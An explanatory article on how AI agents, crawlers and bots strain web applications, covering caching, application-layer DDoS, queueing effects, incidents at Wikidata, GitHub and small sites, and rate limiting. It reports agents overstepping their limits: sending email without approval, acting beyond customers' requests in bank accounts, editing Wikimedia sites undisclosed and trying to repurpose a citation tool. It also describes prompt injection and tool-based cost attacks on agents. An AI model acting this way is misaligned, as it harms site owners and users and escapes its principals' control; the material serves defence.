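# AI agents and the security of web applications: overload, bot detection and monitoring

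## Web applications, bots and AI agents

A web application is a program that people and other programs use over the web, such as a shop, a bank site or a wiki. To be secure, it has to stay available to the people who rely on it, and release data and carry out actions only for those entitled to them. For decades, automated programs have made both requirements harder to meet, because search engines use them to collect pages in bulk and criminals use them to try large numbers of stolen passwords. AI agents, in which a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out, now use web applications too. They fill in forms, compare prices, call interfaces built for programs and look for flaws in software. Site owners have to decide what to let agents do, often without knowing that one is present.

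### The path of a web request

When a shopper types "red kettle" into a shop's search box, the browser sends a request, a short message containing an address, the search words and some headers. Headers are lines that give details such as the browser's name (its user agent string) or the cookie that ties the request to the shopper's login. Many sites receive these requests through a content delivery network (CDN), a worldwide set of servers between visitors and the site. *Web Technologies Security in the AI Era* (Hosain, Shuvo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which internet routing carries each request to the CDN's nearest location and the site's own machines stay shielded behind the CDN.

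The CDN server first looks in its cache, a store of earlier answers. The cache probably has a copy of a kettle photograph or a product page that looks the same to everyone, and the CDN returns it at once. If there is no copy, the CDN forwards the request to the origin server, which runs the shop's program. The program checks the shopper's login, queries the database for matching products, sorts them and assembles a page. The page travels back through the CDN, which may keep a copy for the next person who searches for the same words. Baskets and account pages differ from shopper to shopper, so they normally come from the origin server.

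A cached answer uses almost none of the shop's computing resources, while an answer from the origin requires processor time and database queries. Fastly (2026), which runs one of these networks, found that requests from AI systems reach the origin several times as often as requests from people.

Many applications also have an API, an interface through which programs request data or actions. The shop's phone app might ask the API for kettles and receive just a list of names and prices. A gateway in front of the API typically checks a key or token that identifies the caller, and can limit the caller's rate of requests. APIs matter for security because they give access to the same database and actions as the web pages do, without the buttons and menus. Thales (2026), a company that sells protection for web applications, reports that 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted APIs. Chang (2026), its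 vice president for application security products, adds in *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age* that bots reach the services behind a site with well-formed, authenticated requests, which most filters built for web pages miss.

### Denial of service at the network and application layers

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users by exhausting a resource it depends on. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack does this with traffic from many sources at once.

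Network-layer attacks (layers 3 and 4 in the standard numbering of network functions) send so many packets that they use up the connection's bandwidth, and the packets can be meaningless. Hosain and colleagues explain that CDNs absorb these floods by spreading them over many locations and filtering out the malicious traffic.

An application-layer DDoS attack, also called a layer 7 attack, exhausts a server's computing capacity with requests that all look valid. The attacker chooses functions that require heavy computation on the origin server and adds headers that make the requests bypass the cache. Hosain and colleagues give search and invoice export as examples of such functions. The attack can require very little traffic. Suppose one search takes half a second of processor time and the origin has 16 processor cores. Then 16 ÷ 0.5 = 32 searches a second occupy it completely. At one kilobyte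 per request, that is 32 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home connection can easily carry and a system that monitors only bandwidth would not flag. A careless crawler that works through every combination of a shop's search filters can burden the origin in the same way.

### Kinds of automated client

A bot is any program that makes web requests automatically. The simplest kind is a script, which follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, such as requesting a price page every hour or trying each password on a list. A crawler downloads pages and follows their links in bulk. Search engines have long depended on crawlers, and AI companies now also run them to gather training text. A fetcher retrieves pages when an AI system needs them to answer a user's question, such as what a kettle costs today. In Fastly's data, crawler activity stays fairly level around the clock, while fetcher activity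 more closely follows people's daily routines.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separately named bots for gathering training data, indexing pages for search and answering users' questions, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). A site owner can therefore use the names to allow some bots and block others. This doesn't work for a browsing agent that uses a regular browser and doesn't identify itself.

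A browsing agent carries out tasks in a real browser. It clicks, types and scrolls, and it can act inside the user's account if the user has given it a login. Other agents have security tools, such as a command line, scanners that list an application's reachable parts, and the ability to write and run their own code. They can look for flaws much as a human tester would, with or without the application owner's permission.

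### The browsing agent's loop

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, describe a typical browsing agent as a language model, a set of tools for operating the browser and a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that govern how the agent acts. These parts run in a loop:

1. The software captures the state of the page. It may use the Document Object Model (the browser's structured outline of everything on the page), an annotated screenshot, or both.
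2. The model receives that state together with the task, and outputs a tool call, for instance to click a certain button or type a date into a certain field.
3. The software executes the call through a browser automation framework or through Chrome's own debugging interface.
4. The page changes, the software captures it again, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent gives up.

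Wang and colleagues ran seven such agents on a test site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. Each agent received a written prompt for each of three tasks and worked out the clicks itself. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes. The slowest, the open-source agent Skyvern, took up to ten minutes to book the flight.

For a fixed script, a programmer would have had to inspect the booking form and write down each field and button, and the script would have failed once the site's developers renamed one. The agent reads the new label and continues. This flexibility also weakens the obstacles that sites built against scripts. Wang and colleagues note that agents can use the model's reasoning to solve CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles meant to keep programs out. It makes traffic harder to predict as well. A script's author can list every request it will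 make, but an agent that meets an error page may retry, search again or move to another part of the site, and its operator learns of this only as it happens.

Agents also put their users at risk in a way that scripts do not. A script ignores any text it was not written to look for, but an agent's model takes in the whole page, so a sentence planted there by a stranger can work as an instruction. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Brent Maynard's *이미 사이트에서 활동하고 있는 사일런트 에이전트*, a Korean-language post for the CDN company Akamai, describes problems that early testers found with a consumer agent called Instinct. One tester planted a command in an email, and the agent followed it. Another discovered that the agent had sent an email without approval.

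### Users, operators, sites and attackers

The person who wrote a script was often also the person who wanted the result, but an agent's visit to a site involves more people. The user wants a task done, and the operator (the company or person that runs the agent) wants the agent to work on as many sites as possible. The site's owner wants sales, a working service and safe accounts, and may also want customers to see the advertisements. An attacker can exploit any of these parties by running an agent, posing as a well-known one, or planting instructions where someone else's agent will read them.

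On September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta that drives a browser inside a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the service and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Amazon also builds its own shopping agents, so it had a commercial interest in the dispute as well as a security one.

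Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that the contract Amazon invoked binds the shopper, not Meta. Meta had announced that Muse's browsing would appear to sites as the user's own activity. On August 4, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a US federal appeals court had similarly ruled that the shopper, not the agent's vendor, accesses the site. This is awkward for site owners, because the shopper who is bound by their terms did not choose the individual clicks.

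Banks face the same difficulty with more at stake. Maynard reports that JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on October 13, and that Citi, Schwab and Bank of America imposed similar limits that week. Some agents that banks found in accounts seemed to be doing more than the customer had asked. The customer had supplied the password willingly, so nothing in the requests marked them as unauthorised.

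### Why "bot or human" is the wrong test

Site owners used to get fair results by admitting people and a few known search crivers and treating other automation with suspicion. Akamai's *Agentic AI Is Here* gives an example where this rough rule fails. A customer sends an AI agent to book a table at a restaurant, and the restaurant welcomes the booking. The same agent could also book every table in seconds. Because the software is identical in both cases, the restaurant can't decide which booking to refuse just by detecting a bot.

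The rule fails in the other direction too. Attackers disguise their programs as people's browsers. According to Thales, bots posed as Chrome in 41% of bot attacks in 2025. Honest customers' agents can also look like the customers themselves at first, because they run in real browsers, sometimes on the customer's own computer. Sites can search for subtler traits, known as fingerprints, or ask agents to prove their identity with cryptographic signatures. Neither method would solve the restaurant's problem, because a correctly identified agent can still book every table.

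Thales has responded by adding AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots, but the categories overlap in its own data. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) reports that more than 10% of sessions by AI fetchers and nearly 9% of those by AI crawlers triggered Thales's rules for bad bots. These figures are weak evidence of malice, because many of the blocks came from customers' own policies about which AI tools to admit.

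### How much traffic is automated

Thales attributes 53% of internet traffic in 2025 to bots, with bad bots producing 40% of all traffic and benign ones 13%. Chang describes the 40% as actively malicious, but Business Standard's *Bots dominate web traffic as AI reshapes online threat landscape* (2026) calls it "bad or unverified", a much weaker claim because an unidentified program may be harmless. The label matters even more in Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026), which attributes 49% of requests in January 2026 to bots and classes 99% of those as unwanted, including API clients whose identity Fastly could not verify. Fastly had put the bot share at 29% for the third quarter of 2025. New bots alone can hardly explain a rise of 20 points in a few months.

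Figures from one network can differ just as widely. In June 2026 the head of the CDN company Cloudflare announced that bots had overtaken people, with 57.5% of requests, according to Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (2026). Cloudflare's data for the same month also give a bot share of 34.8%, rising to 35.5% for the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The higher figure covers only requests for web pages themselves, as Affiverse (2026) explains, while the lower one covers requests of every kind. A person's browser also loads the pictures, fonts and scripts on a page, often dozens of files, while a crawler may load only the page. Reclassifying traffic can also change the figures. TechnologyChecker saw the bot share rise by about two points on a single day in September, in several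 unrelated countries at once, and suspects a change in labelling.

For AI traffic, the largest recent count comes from DataDome, a bot-detection company, which recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second. Most of these did not come from agents in the sense used above. Help Net Security reports that two Meta crawlers alone sent 49.7% of them, while agents driving a browser sent 58.2 million requests in September. That is about 0.7% of the month's AI traffic, if the quarter's total was spread evenly over its months. But requests from browser-driving agents were up from 12.5 million in August, and some reach sensitive pages. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% went to pages such as logins, payments and forms.

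Fastly measured growth on a fixed group of customers so that new clients wouldn't inflate the trend. AI requests to these customers rose about 30% from January to May 2026, roughly 6.5 times as fast as human traffic. In May, crawlers sent 85% of the AI requests and fetchers sent 15%. There is no settled definition of an AI request. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.2% of page requests to AI bots and listed Google's crawler, which gathers pages for both search and AI training, separately at 4.5%. Counting Google's crawler as an AI bot would roughly double the AI share.

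Each of these companies sees only the traffic of its own customers. Even Cloudflare handles little more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Sites that pay for bot protection probably also attract more bots than most, and all of these companies sell that protection, so they benefit from reporting large and alarming numbers. The counts of AI traffic can also be too low, because they include only the clients that a company can recognise. An undeclared agent working in ordinary Chrome on a customer's laptop may well be counted as human.

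## How automated requests overload a web application

Serving a cached response uses far fewer computing resources than serving one from the origin server, so the volume of bot traffic is a poor guide to the strain it causes. A site can seem to run normally for months and then become very slow after a small rise in traffic. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why.

### Response times near full capacity

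Think of the origin server as a single counter that serves requests in the order they arrive. On average λ requests arrive each second, and the server could finish μ a second if it never stood idle. The mean response time T, from a request's arrival to the finished answer, is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

When a request arrives, an average of N others are already in the system, and it has to wait for them to finish. Each request, including the new one, takes an average of 1/μ seconds to process, so the new request spends an average of T = (N + 1)/μ seconds in the system. N also equals λT, because λ requests arrive each second and each stays for T seconds on average. Substituting λT for N and solving for T gives T = 1/(μ − λ).

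Response time therefore depends on spare capacity, μ − λ. It doubles each time spare capacity halves, and each doubling takes a smaller increase in the request rate than the one before.

AI traffic uses up spare capacity quickly because much of it gets past the cache. In May 2026, Fastly forwarded less than 9% of human requests to the origin server, but more than 51% of AI requests. Suppose a shop's origin can answer 100 requests a second, its human visitors send 900 a second, and Fastly's shares apply, rounded to 9% and 51%. The human visitors would use 81 of the 100, and about 37 AI requests a second would use up the remaining 19.

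| Requests per second | Reaching the origin | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 900 human | 81 | 53 ms |
| 930 human | 83.7 | 61 ms |
| 900 human, 30 AI | 96.3 | 270 ms |
| 900 human, 40 AI | 101.4 | no stable value |

The 30 AI requests are about 3% of the traffic, but they make the shop five times slower for everyone. Thirty more requests from people would barely slow it. At 40 AI requests a second, requests arrive faster than the server can process them, and the queue grows by 1.4 requests a second. After ten minutes, 840 requests are waiting, and a new visitor waits more than eight seconds.

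This shop was already using 81% of its capacity before any AI requests arrived. At 50%, the same 30 AI requests would have raised the response time from 20 to 29 milliseconds, an increase too small to draw complaints. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, and that the time needed to answer them varies widely. Bots often send requests in bursts, which slow a server more than random arrivals do. A server with several processor cores stays fast at higher loads, but its response times climb just as steeply as it nears full capacity.

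Origin requests also differ in how much processing time they need. For a single server with random arrivals, the mean wait before service is λE[S²] / 2(1 − ρ), where λ is the arrival rate, S is the time one request takes, E[S²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the share of capacity in use. Because S is squared, a few slow requests can increase the mean wait out of proportion to their number. A server that receives 50 requests a second, each taking 10 milliseconds, uses half its capacity and has a mean wait of 5 milliseconds. Adding one 0.4-second query each second increases the number of requests by only 2%, but raises the mean wait to 825 milliseconds because ordinary visitors' requests queue behind the slow query.

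Clients can make a server's overload worse. People reload a page that does not appear, and programs repeat requests that fail. If a share f of all attempts fails and clients keep trying until they succeed, each original request becomes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average, which is two when half fail and ten when 90% fail. The server may also keep computing responses for visitors who have already left.

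### Why AI requests miss the cache

Fastly's explanation is that AI systems look for whatever has changed, such as prices, stock levels and recent articles. In Lupa.cz's *AI agenti zaplavují internet*, Václav Skála of the Czech hosting company vshosting says instead that bots follow every link on a page and so reach pages of a shop that customers never visit. The cache holds no copy of those pages, so the server has to generate each one. Since crawlers send most of the AI requests on Fastly's network, Skála's explanation probably accounts for more of the load.

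Bots made about 35% of Wikipedia's page views in 2025 but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, according to the film-data researcher Follows (2026) in *What just happened to TheNumbers.com should worry us all*. If both figures cover the same requests, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most resource-intensive. Fastly's ratio is about six. Some difference is to be expected, since Fastly counts trips to the origin for AI traffic alone, across many sites.

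### Floods, costly queries and protocol abuse

The crudest way to overload a server on purpose is to raise the request rate, λ. In a request flood, an attacker builds or rents a botnet (a collection of hijacked devices such as home routers and cameras) and has each device request ordinary pages. Blocking every address that sends more than ten requests a second does little against 20,000 devices that each send two a second, for a total of 40,000 requests a second.

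An attacker with fewer machines can send requests that take more computation, such as the searches and invoice exports described earlier. The attacker has to learn enough about the application to find a function that is slow to compute and open to the public, and AI can shorten that search. In Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026), Maynard writes that the techniques are familiar, but that attackers now discover an application's endpoints faster, probe their parameters more efficiently and adjust their requests continuously.

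Other attacks exploit the rules that browsers and servers use to communicate. HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol published in 2015, lets a client send many requests over one connection without waiting for the answers. Servers cap the number of requests a client may have open at once, often at around 100. In the Rapid Reset attack, which Google, Amazon and Cloudflare disclosed in October 2023, the client cancelled each request immediately after sending it. A cancelled request no longer counted towards the cap, although the server had already started work on it, so the client could send requests as fast as its connection allowed. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests a second. Developers then changed server software to close a connection if the client cancels requests too often.

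### Attacks on the bill

Many sites rent cloud servers and automatically add more when load rises. This keeps the site up during a flood of requests, but its owner pays for the extra servers. Akamai lists surprise infrastructure bills, slow pages and exhausted staff among the most harmful results of the attacks it observed in 2025. Security researchers call a deliberate attempt to cause such costs "denial of wallet". *Persistent Billable State* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Kelly, Glavin and Barrett that defined the term for serverless computing, where a cloud company charges for each run of a small program.

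Applications that call an AI model are more exposed, because every question costs money. If a shop's assistant costs one cent per question, a script that asks one question a second costs the shop $864 a day, at a rate too low to trigger a flood alarm. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a comparison of classic web attacks with attacks on language models, describes long, multi-step prompts, spread over many sessions, that force repeated model runs, database lookups and API calls. It also cites an attack that made a model service respond up to 280 times more slowly.

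Attackers can target an agent through its tools as well as its prompt, because agents call tools run by other companies and a tool's replies affect what the agent does next. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) used a search algorithm to turn harmless tool servers into versions that drew an agent into long, wasteful exchanges. The agent still finished its task correctly, so checking the final answer would not have revealed the attack. The cost per query rose by up to 658 times, which would raise the cost of a one-cent query to $6.58. The tests ran in an emulator with canned tool replies and one tool at a time, so this figure is a laboratory maximum, not an estimate for a working service.

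*OverServe* (2026) examines business software with a built-in agent, where the software company pays for the model and customers may connect their own tools. The agent stopped normally when given a crafted prompt without the added tool, or the added tool with an ordinary prompt. The crafted prompt and added tool together kept the agent checking the status long after it had done its job, because background updates kept the status at "pending" and the tool reported this accurately. A filter that looks for false or malicious text would have found nothing. The software company would need to limit how long an agent may run and how much it may spend.

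Such limits would also help against accidents. *Persistent Billable State* cites Khan's 2026 catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

### Agent services as amplifiers

In an amplification attack, a small message to a third party causes a much larger load on the victim. Attackers have long used DNS servers for this, sending a short query with the victim's address forged as the sender so that the server sends a long reply to the victim. Attackers can use an AI service that fetches web pages in the same way without forging an address, because the service is designed to send requests to other people's sites.

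In January 2025 the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch published a flaw in ChatGPT that could have been used to overload websites. Qrator Labs' *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025) explains that when ChatGPT cited web sources, it could pass a list of links to an internal API, and OpenAI's crawler would fetch the pages. The API did not limit the length of the list or detect when thousands of slightly different links led to the same site. It also accepted lists from people who had not logged in. One request to the API could have sent the crawler to a single site thousands of times in parallel, from about 20 of OpenAI's IP addresses. A site that blocked those addresses would also have blocked requests made for genuine ChatGPT users.

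Claburn, who reported the flaw for The Register that month, put the amplification at 20 to 5,000 or more requests for each one the attacker sent, and said the flood might or might not be enough to take down a given site. In queueing terms, the outcome would depend on the site's spare capacity and on whether its cache recognised the varied links as one page. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) reports that Flesch recommended capping the number of links, checking for duplicates and limiting the rate of requests.

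According to Qrator Labs, Flesch wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft and a bug-reporting platform for weeks without getting a meaningful reply. OpenAI disabled the API in late January, after press coverage of the flaw, and Flesch's demonstration stopped working. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, describes what attackers could have done but does not name any site that was harmed.

Ordinary use also multiplies requests, on a smaller scale. Skála asked the AI search service Perplexity to recommend a gift from a simple online shop, with some invented requirements. Perplexity sent the shop about 20 requests at once, going through several categories and opening various products. A human shopper would have opened those pages one after another, reading in between. This was a single trial by a company that sells hosting and bot protection. If the result is typical, two people a second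 asking similar questions would produce the 40 AI requests a second that were enough to exceed the example shop's capacity above.

A burst of 20 requests hardly affects a small online shop that has its own server. Skála worries more about servers that host a thousand domains, where such bursts can coincide and exhaust the machine's resources.

### Botnets and AI in recorded attacks

In its *DDoS Threat Report* for the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) says it blocked 14.4 trillion HTTP DDoS requests from July to September, or about 1.8 million a second on average. Akamai recorded a 104% rise in layer 7 attacks from 2023 to 2025. The two reports offer little evidence that AI agents have caused a wave of attacks, although both figures are consistent with that idea.

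Cloudflare's report attributes the quarter's many short attacks to "booters", services that carry out DDoS attacks for paying customers, and the heavier traffic to botnets of hijacked household devices. It does not mention AI agents. Attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, apparently because authorities had dismantled four of the largest botnets earlier in the year. In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) similarly linked a decline after April to a 21-country operation against more than 75,000 users of attack-for-hire services.

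The trend also weakly supports this conclusion. Cloudflare blocked 29.64 trillion HTTP attack requests in the first half of the year, an average of 14.8 trillion per quarter, and slightly fewer than that average in the third quarter. But DataDome's count of AI requests rose sharply between the second and third quarters. If agents were responsible for much of the attack traffic, both counts would probably have risen, unless the police operations offset the growth.

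Akamai says rentable botnets such as Aisuru and Kimwolf make attacks easily accessible, and calls AI "a force multiplier, not a stand-alone category of risk." Cost alone makes this plausible. A hijacked camera sends requests at someone else's expense, while an agent needs a model run for nearly every step and can take minutes to make a single booking. Having a language model choose each request would be impractical for an attack that sends a million requests a second.

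AI could still play a smaller role that these reports wouldn't show. An attacker could use an agent to find a site's slowest function and then have a botnet call it. The traffic would still come from cameras and routers, and would look to Cloudflare like any other botnet attack. Cloudflare also reports much more about the origin of network-layer attacks than about who sent the 14.4 trillion HTTP requests.

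### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Agents are more likely to cause unintended overload. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published an investigation into AI agents on its sites, focusing on OpenAI's. The Foundation believes that OpenAI's agents sent millions of requests to its public APIs and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata, a free database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a library of pictures and other media. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone run complex searches of the database. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" of the query service in May.

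The agents also made edits without disclosing that they were bots or obtaining the community's approval, although Wikipedia's rules require both. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation considers these potentially malicious and believes the agents meant to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried, without success, to fetch data through Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Others wrote notes about their tasks in it. The Foundation found no sign that agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised any data.

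Its engineers had documented the May outage long before this statement. Their working log, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), shows how trouble in one service spread to another:

1. On May 7 aggressive scrapers (programs that extract data in bulk) began sending queries to the service. Its database could not keep up, and queries from many users timed out.
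2. The overloaded database began to reject requests automatically. It also rejected those from Wikimedia's own updating program, which copies new Wikidata edits into the query service. The answers that users did receive became more and more out of date.
3. Wikidata has a safeguard that slows down requests when the query service lags too far behind. The safeguard took effect, and the main Wikidata site began to turn away requests too.

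On Friday, May 8, the engineers limited the clients that appeared to be causing the load, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had chosen these clients from a sample of one in 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, and the sample had missed one scraper. They found it on Monday in the query service's own logs. When they blocked it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

The size of the sample may explain the miss. A scraper that sends one query a second would appear in such a sample only about 28 times an hour, among requests from every reader of Wikipedia. It could still do a lot of damage if each query kept the database busy for many seconds, so counting requests is a poor way to find the client that uses the most computing time.

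In its formal incident report, filed under May 13, Wikimedia dated the outage from the afternoon of May 7 to midday on May 11, nearly 95 hours, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). At the worst point, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old. The emergency limits also blocked some legitimate users.

How much of this OpenAI caused is unknown. The engineers blamed scrapers but named no operator, and the Foundation has not said whether the scraper missing from the sample belonged to OpenAI. Its statement also gave no dates for the hundreds of thousands of queries. If 300,000 queries had all fallen within the outage, they would have averaged about 0.9 a second, which is a trivial load for simple lookups but a serious one for heavy queries. They would have mattered far less if spread over several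 months.

The query service was also fragile. Novaknown notes that it runs on a database program whose development stopped in 2018, and that scrapers had already taken it down completely in January. While restoring it that month, an engineer hastily imposed a block that shut out a user whose program sent two requests an hour. The January outage weakens the case that OpenAI's agents were the main cause in May, because other scrapers had taken the service down without any known help from them. The agents' traffic was still a problem, because it added load to a service that volunteers and researchers depend on, and because the agents' operator was hard to identify.

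A large company may send heavy traffic without anyone there deciding to. Wikimedia Foundation staff said in slides for an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting that big companies don't always know what they are sending, and that several of their teams may separately collect the same data. The Foundation reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. Novaknown reported that by September 26, 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called misaligned agent activity, under criteria that include impairing a service's availability.

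### Smaller sites

A site with no engineers on call may notice only that its pages have become slow. The ten language versions of Balistas, a Czech online shop for weapons that don't require a licence, slowed down without a matching rise in customers. Lupa.cz's *E-shopy jsou pod náporem AI botů* reports that the cause was partly an AI bot from Meta, which sent up to 150,000 requests a day to the Czech version alone. Even 150,000 requests a day averages only 1.7 a second, so either the requests came in bursts, the pages took a lot of computation to generate, or the other nine versions were receiving similar traffic on the same server. Bingbot, Microsoft's long-established search crawler, also added to the load.

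In February, a shop hosted by vshosting asked the company to switch off its bot protection to see whether the shop needed it. The load jumped at once, and over the next twelve days the server kept about twelve processor cores busy instead of the usual five. More than half of its computing work was therefore going to traffic that the protection normally blocked. That traffic included bots of every kind, so the result gives only an upper limit on the load from AI systems.

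museum-digital (2025), a platform on which museums publish their collections, used to receive 10 to 30 requests a second. A year later, it often received 500 to 700, and between November 27 and December 6, 2025, it had its least stable week in about four years. Its staff identified scraping as one of two causes.

The traffic to The-Numbers.com, a site for film box-office data, is harder to interpret because it included attempts to break in. Bruce Nash, who founded the site in 1997 and still runs it, told Follows that AI crawlers first increased the load around 2024. Nash attributes a larger increase around December 2025 to agents that fetch pages in response to prompts and to people writing their own scraping agents. By early 2026, people accounted for only 10% of the traffic. The team spent about 90% of its time keeping the old site running and the rest building a replacement.

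The site was hard to protect with a cache. It had about two million pages, generated by some 160,000 source files, and most visitors presumably wanted the latest films. A crawler that requests ten pages a second needs a little over two days to read the whole site, and most of its requests will be for pages that nobody else has opened recently.

The servers for The Numbers failed early on March 5, 2026. Nash's team first blamed the volume of AI traffic. The logs then showed that some visitors had been using ordinary addresses while others had searched for back doors for months. The betting site Polymarket uses figures from The Numbers to settle weekly bets on film openings, so anyone who saw or altered those figures early could make money. On the advice of a friend in cybersecurity, the team never switched the old server back on. They opened a much reduced site on new machines on March 13.

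Follows finds it plausible that someone used AI to gain an edge in the betting market, but does not conclude what brought the site down or who was responsible. Hackaday's shorter retelling lists prediction-market bots among the major sources of traffic, which goes beyond what Nash said. The strongest evidence is about the months before the collapse, when handling automated traffic took up nearly all of a small team's working time. Nash's link between the December wave and agents is an informed guess based on watching the logs.

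Bandwidth can be expensive even when a site stays up. Follows reports that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in one month from Read the Docs, a non-profit host of software documentation, which had to pay more than $5,000 for the bandwidth.

### GitHub and the load from coding agents

GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and developing software, has linked its capacity problems to agents. Its case differs from Wikimedia's because the agents mostly work for paying customers and use the service as intended. GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic development.

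The same report lists nine incidents, most of them triggered by something other than load. One began when a database column ran out of numbers. In another, an automated review system suspended an account that GitHub's own software depended on. Faulty configuration changes, a failed switchover between machines and an outage at a model provider caused others. Load played a clear part on May 4. A database migration had run without trouble for hours, but as traffic neared its weekly peak, the two together used up the available database connections. The queue formula predicts this sort of failure, and a server with plenty of spare capacity would have absorbed the migration.

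By August, capacity had become a more direct cause. GitHub (2026) reported five incidents that month and described three as failures of systems running close to their limits. In its account of August 26, GitHub conceded that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with growth and peak load. The longest disruption to the main site came on August 17, when a new traffic peak overwhelmed one data centre's load balancers, the machines that distribute requests. The disruption lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*.

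Retries made that outage much longer. A bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, made it answer each failed login request with a burst of further requests. The newsletter Main Branch reports that traffic to the affected service rose from between 7,000 and 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. The extra traffic came from copies of VS Code, not from attackers or scrapers. Most of GitHub recovered at 16:36 UTC, but this service did not recover until 21:02.

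The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* is sceptical of GitHub's explanation. GitHub's chart of the surge had no scale on its vertical axis, and the newsletter obtained the underlying data. It found that load had grown about 3.5 times in two years, with much of the increase in recent months, and asked why other companies had coped with similar growth. Request counts may understate the work, since a single pull request (a proposed change to a program) can involve file storage, permission checks, automated tests and search, according to GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov. But even 3.5-fold growth would take a service from 30% of its capacity to 105% if it added none. Growth of that size can explain outages at a company that failed to expand in time, and agents may well have caused most of it. GitHub sells coding agents itself, so it had better warning than Wikimedia or The Numbers that they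 were coming.

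## Limiting how much load one client can cause

Site owners can limit how much of a server each client uses, even if they don't know whether the client is a person, a crawler or an agent. Most start with a rate limiter, which refuses or delays requests above a set rate.

### The token bucket

The token-bucket algorithm gives each client a bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Each request uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request or delays it until a token is available.

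The server only has to remember how many tokens a client had left and when it last sent a request. When the next request arrives Δt seconds later, the server calculates

tokens = min(b, tokens + r × Δt)

If the client has at least one token, the server subtracts one and answers the request. Otherwise it typically returns status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a header indicating how long to wait.

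If a client is limited to a burst of b requests and a steady rate of r requests per second, it can get at most b + rt requests through in any period of t seconds. With b = 20 and r = 1, the burst of about 20 requests that Perplexity sent to a small shop would pass at once, and the next minute would allow 60 more. A cruder limiter that allows 60 requests per clock minute would let a client send 60 in the last second of one minute and another 60 in the first second of the next.

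The payments company Stripe uses a token bucket to limit how many requests each user can send to its API. Its engineer Tarjan writes in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that this limiter rejected millions of requests in one month, especially from customers' runaway test scripts. An agent stuck in a loop would hit the same limit. Before Stripe enforces a new limiter, it runs it without blocking anyone to see which users would be affected.

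### Addresses, accounts and keys

The owner also has to decide which requests count as coming from one client. The IP address is the easiest key because every request has one, but a limit per address fails when traffic comes from many addresses. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, 10,000 addresses can still send 10,000 requests a second in total. The example shop described earlier, whose origin can answer 100 requests a second, would need to limit each address to 36 requests an hour to handle that traffic. Many ordinary shoppers would exceed that limit, particularly where an office or mobile network puts hundreds of people behind one address.

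Scrapers can evade a per-address limit by spreading their requests across many addresses. Corbet (2025), in *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge*, describes traffic to the Linux news site LWN from millions of addresses, none of which sent more than two or three requests in a week. A million addresses sending three requests each over a week would produce about five requests a second, and no usable per-address limit would stop any of them. LWN slowed some other scrapers by applying one limit to each block of 256 neighbouring addresses, but that only works when a scraper's addresses are close together. Scrapers can also rent addresses scattered across household connections. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the Aisuru botnet, with at least 700,000 infected devices, was helping to supply such addresses to data-harvesting operations linked to AI projects.

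Other keys are harder to multiply, but each can also penalise the wrong people.

| Key | How a heavy client gets around it | Who may suffer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Rents more addresses | People who share an address |
| Account | Registers or steals more accounts | A customer whose own agent overruns |
| API key | Obtains more keys | Every program that uses the same key |
| Verified agent | Sends unsigned traffic instead | Everyone else who uses that agent |

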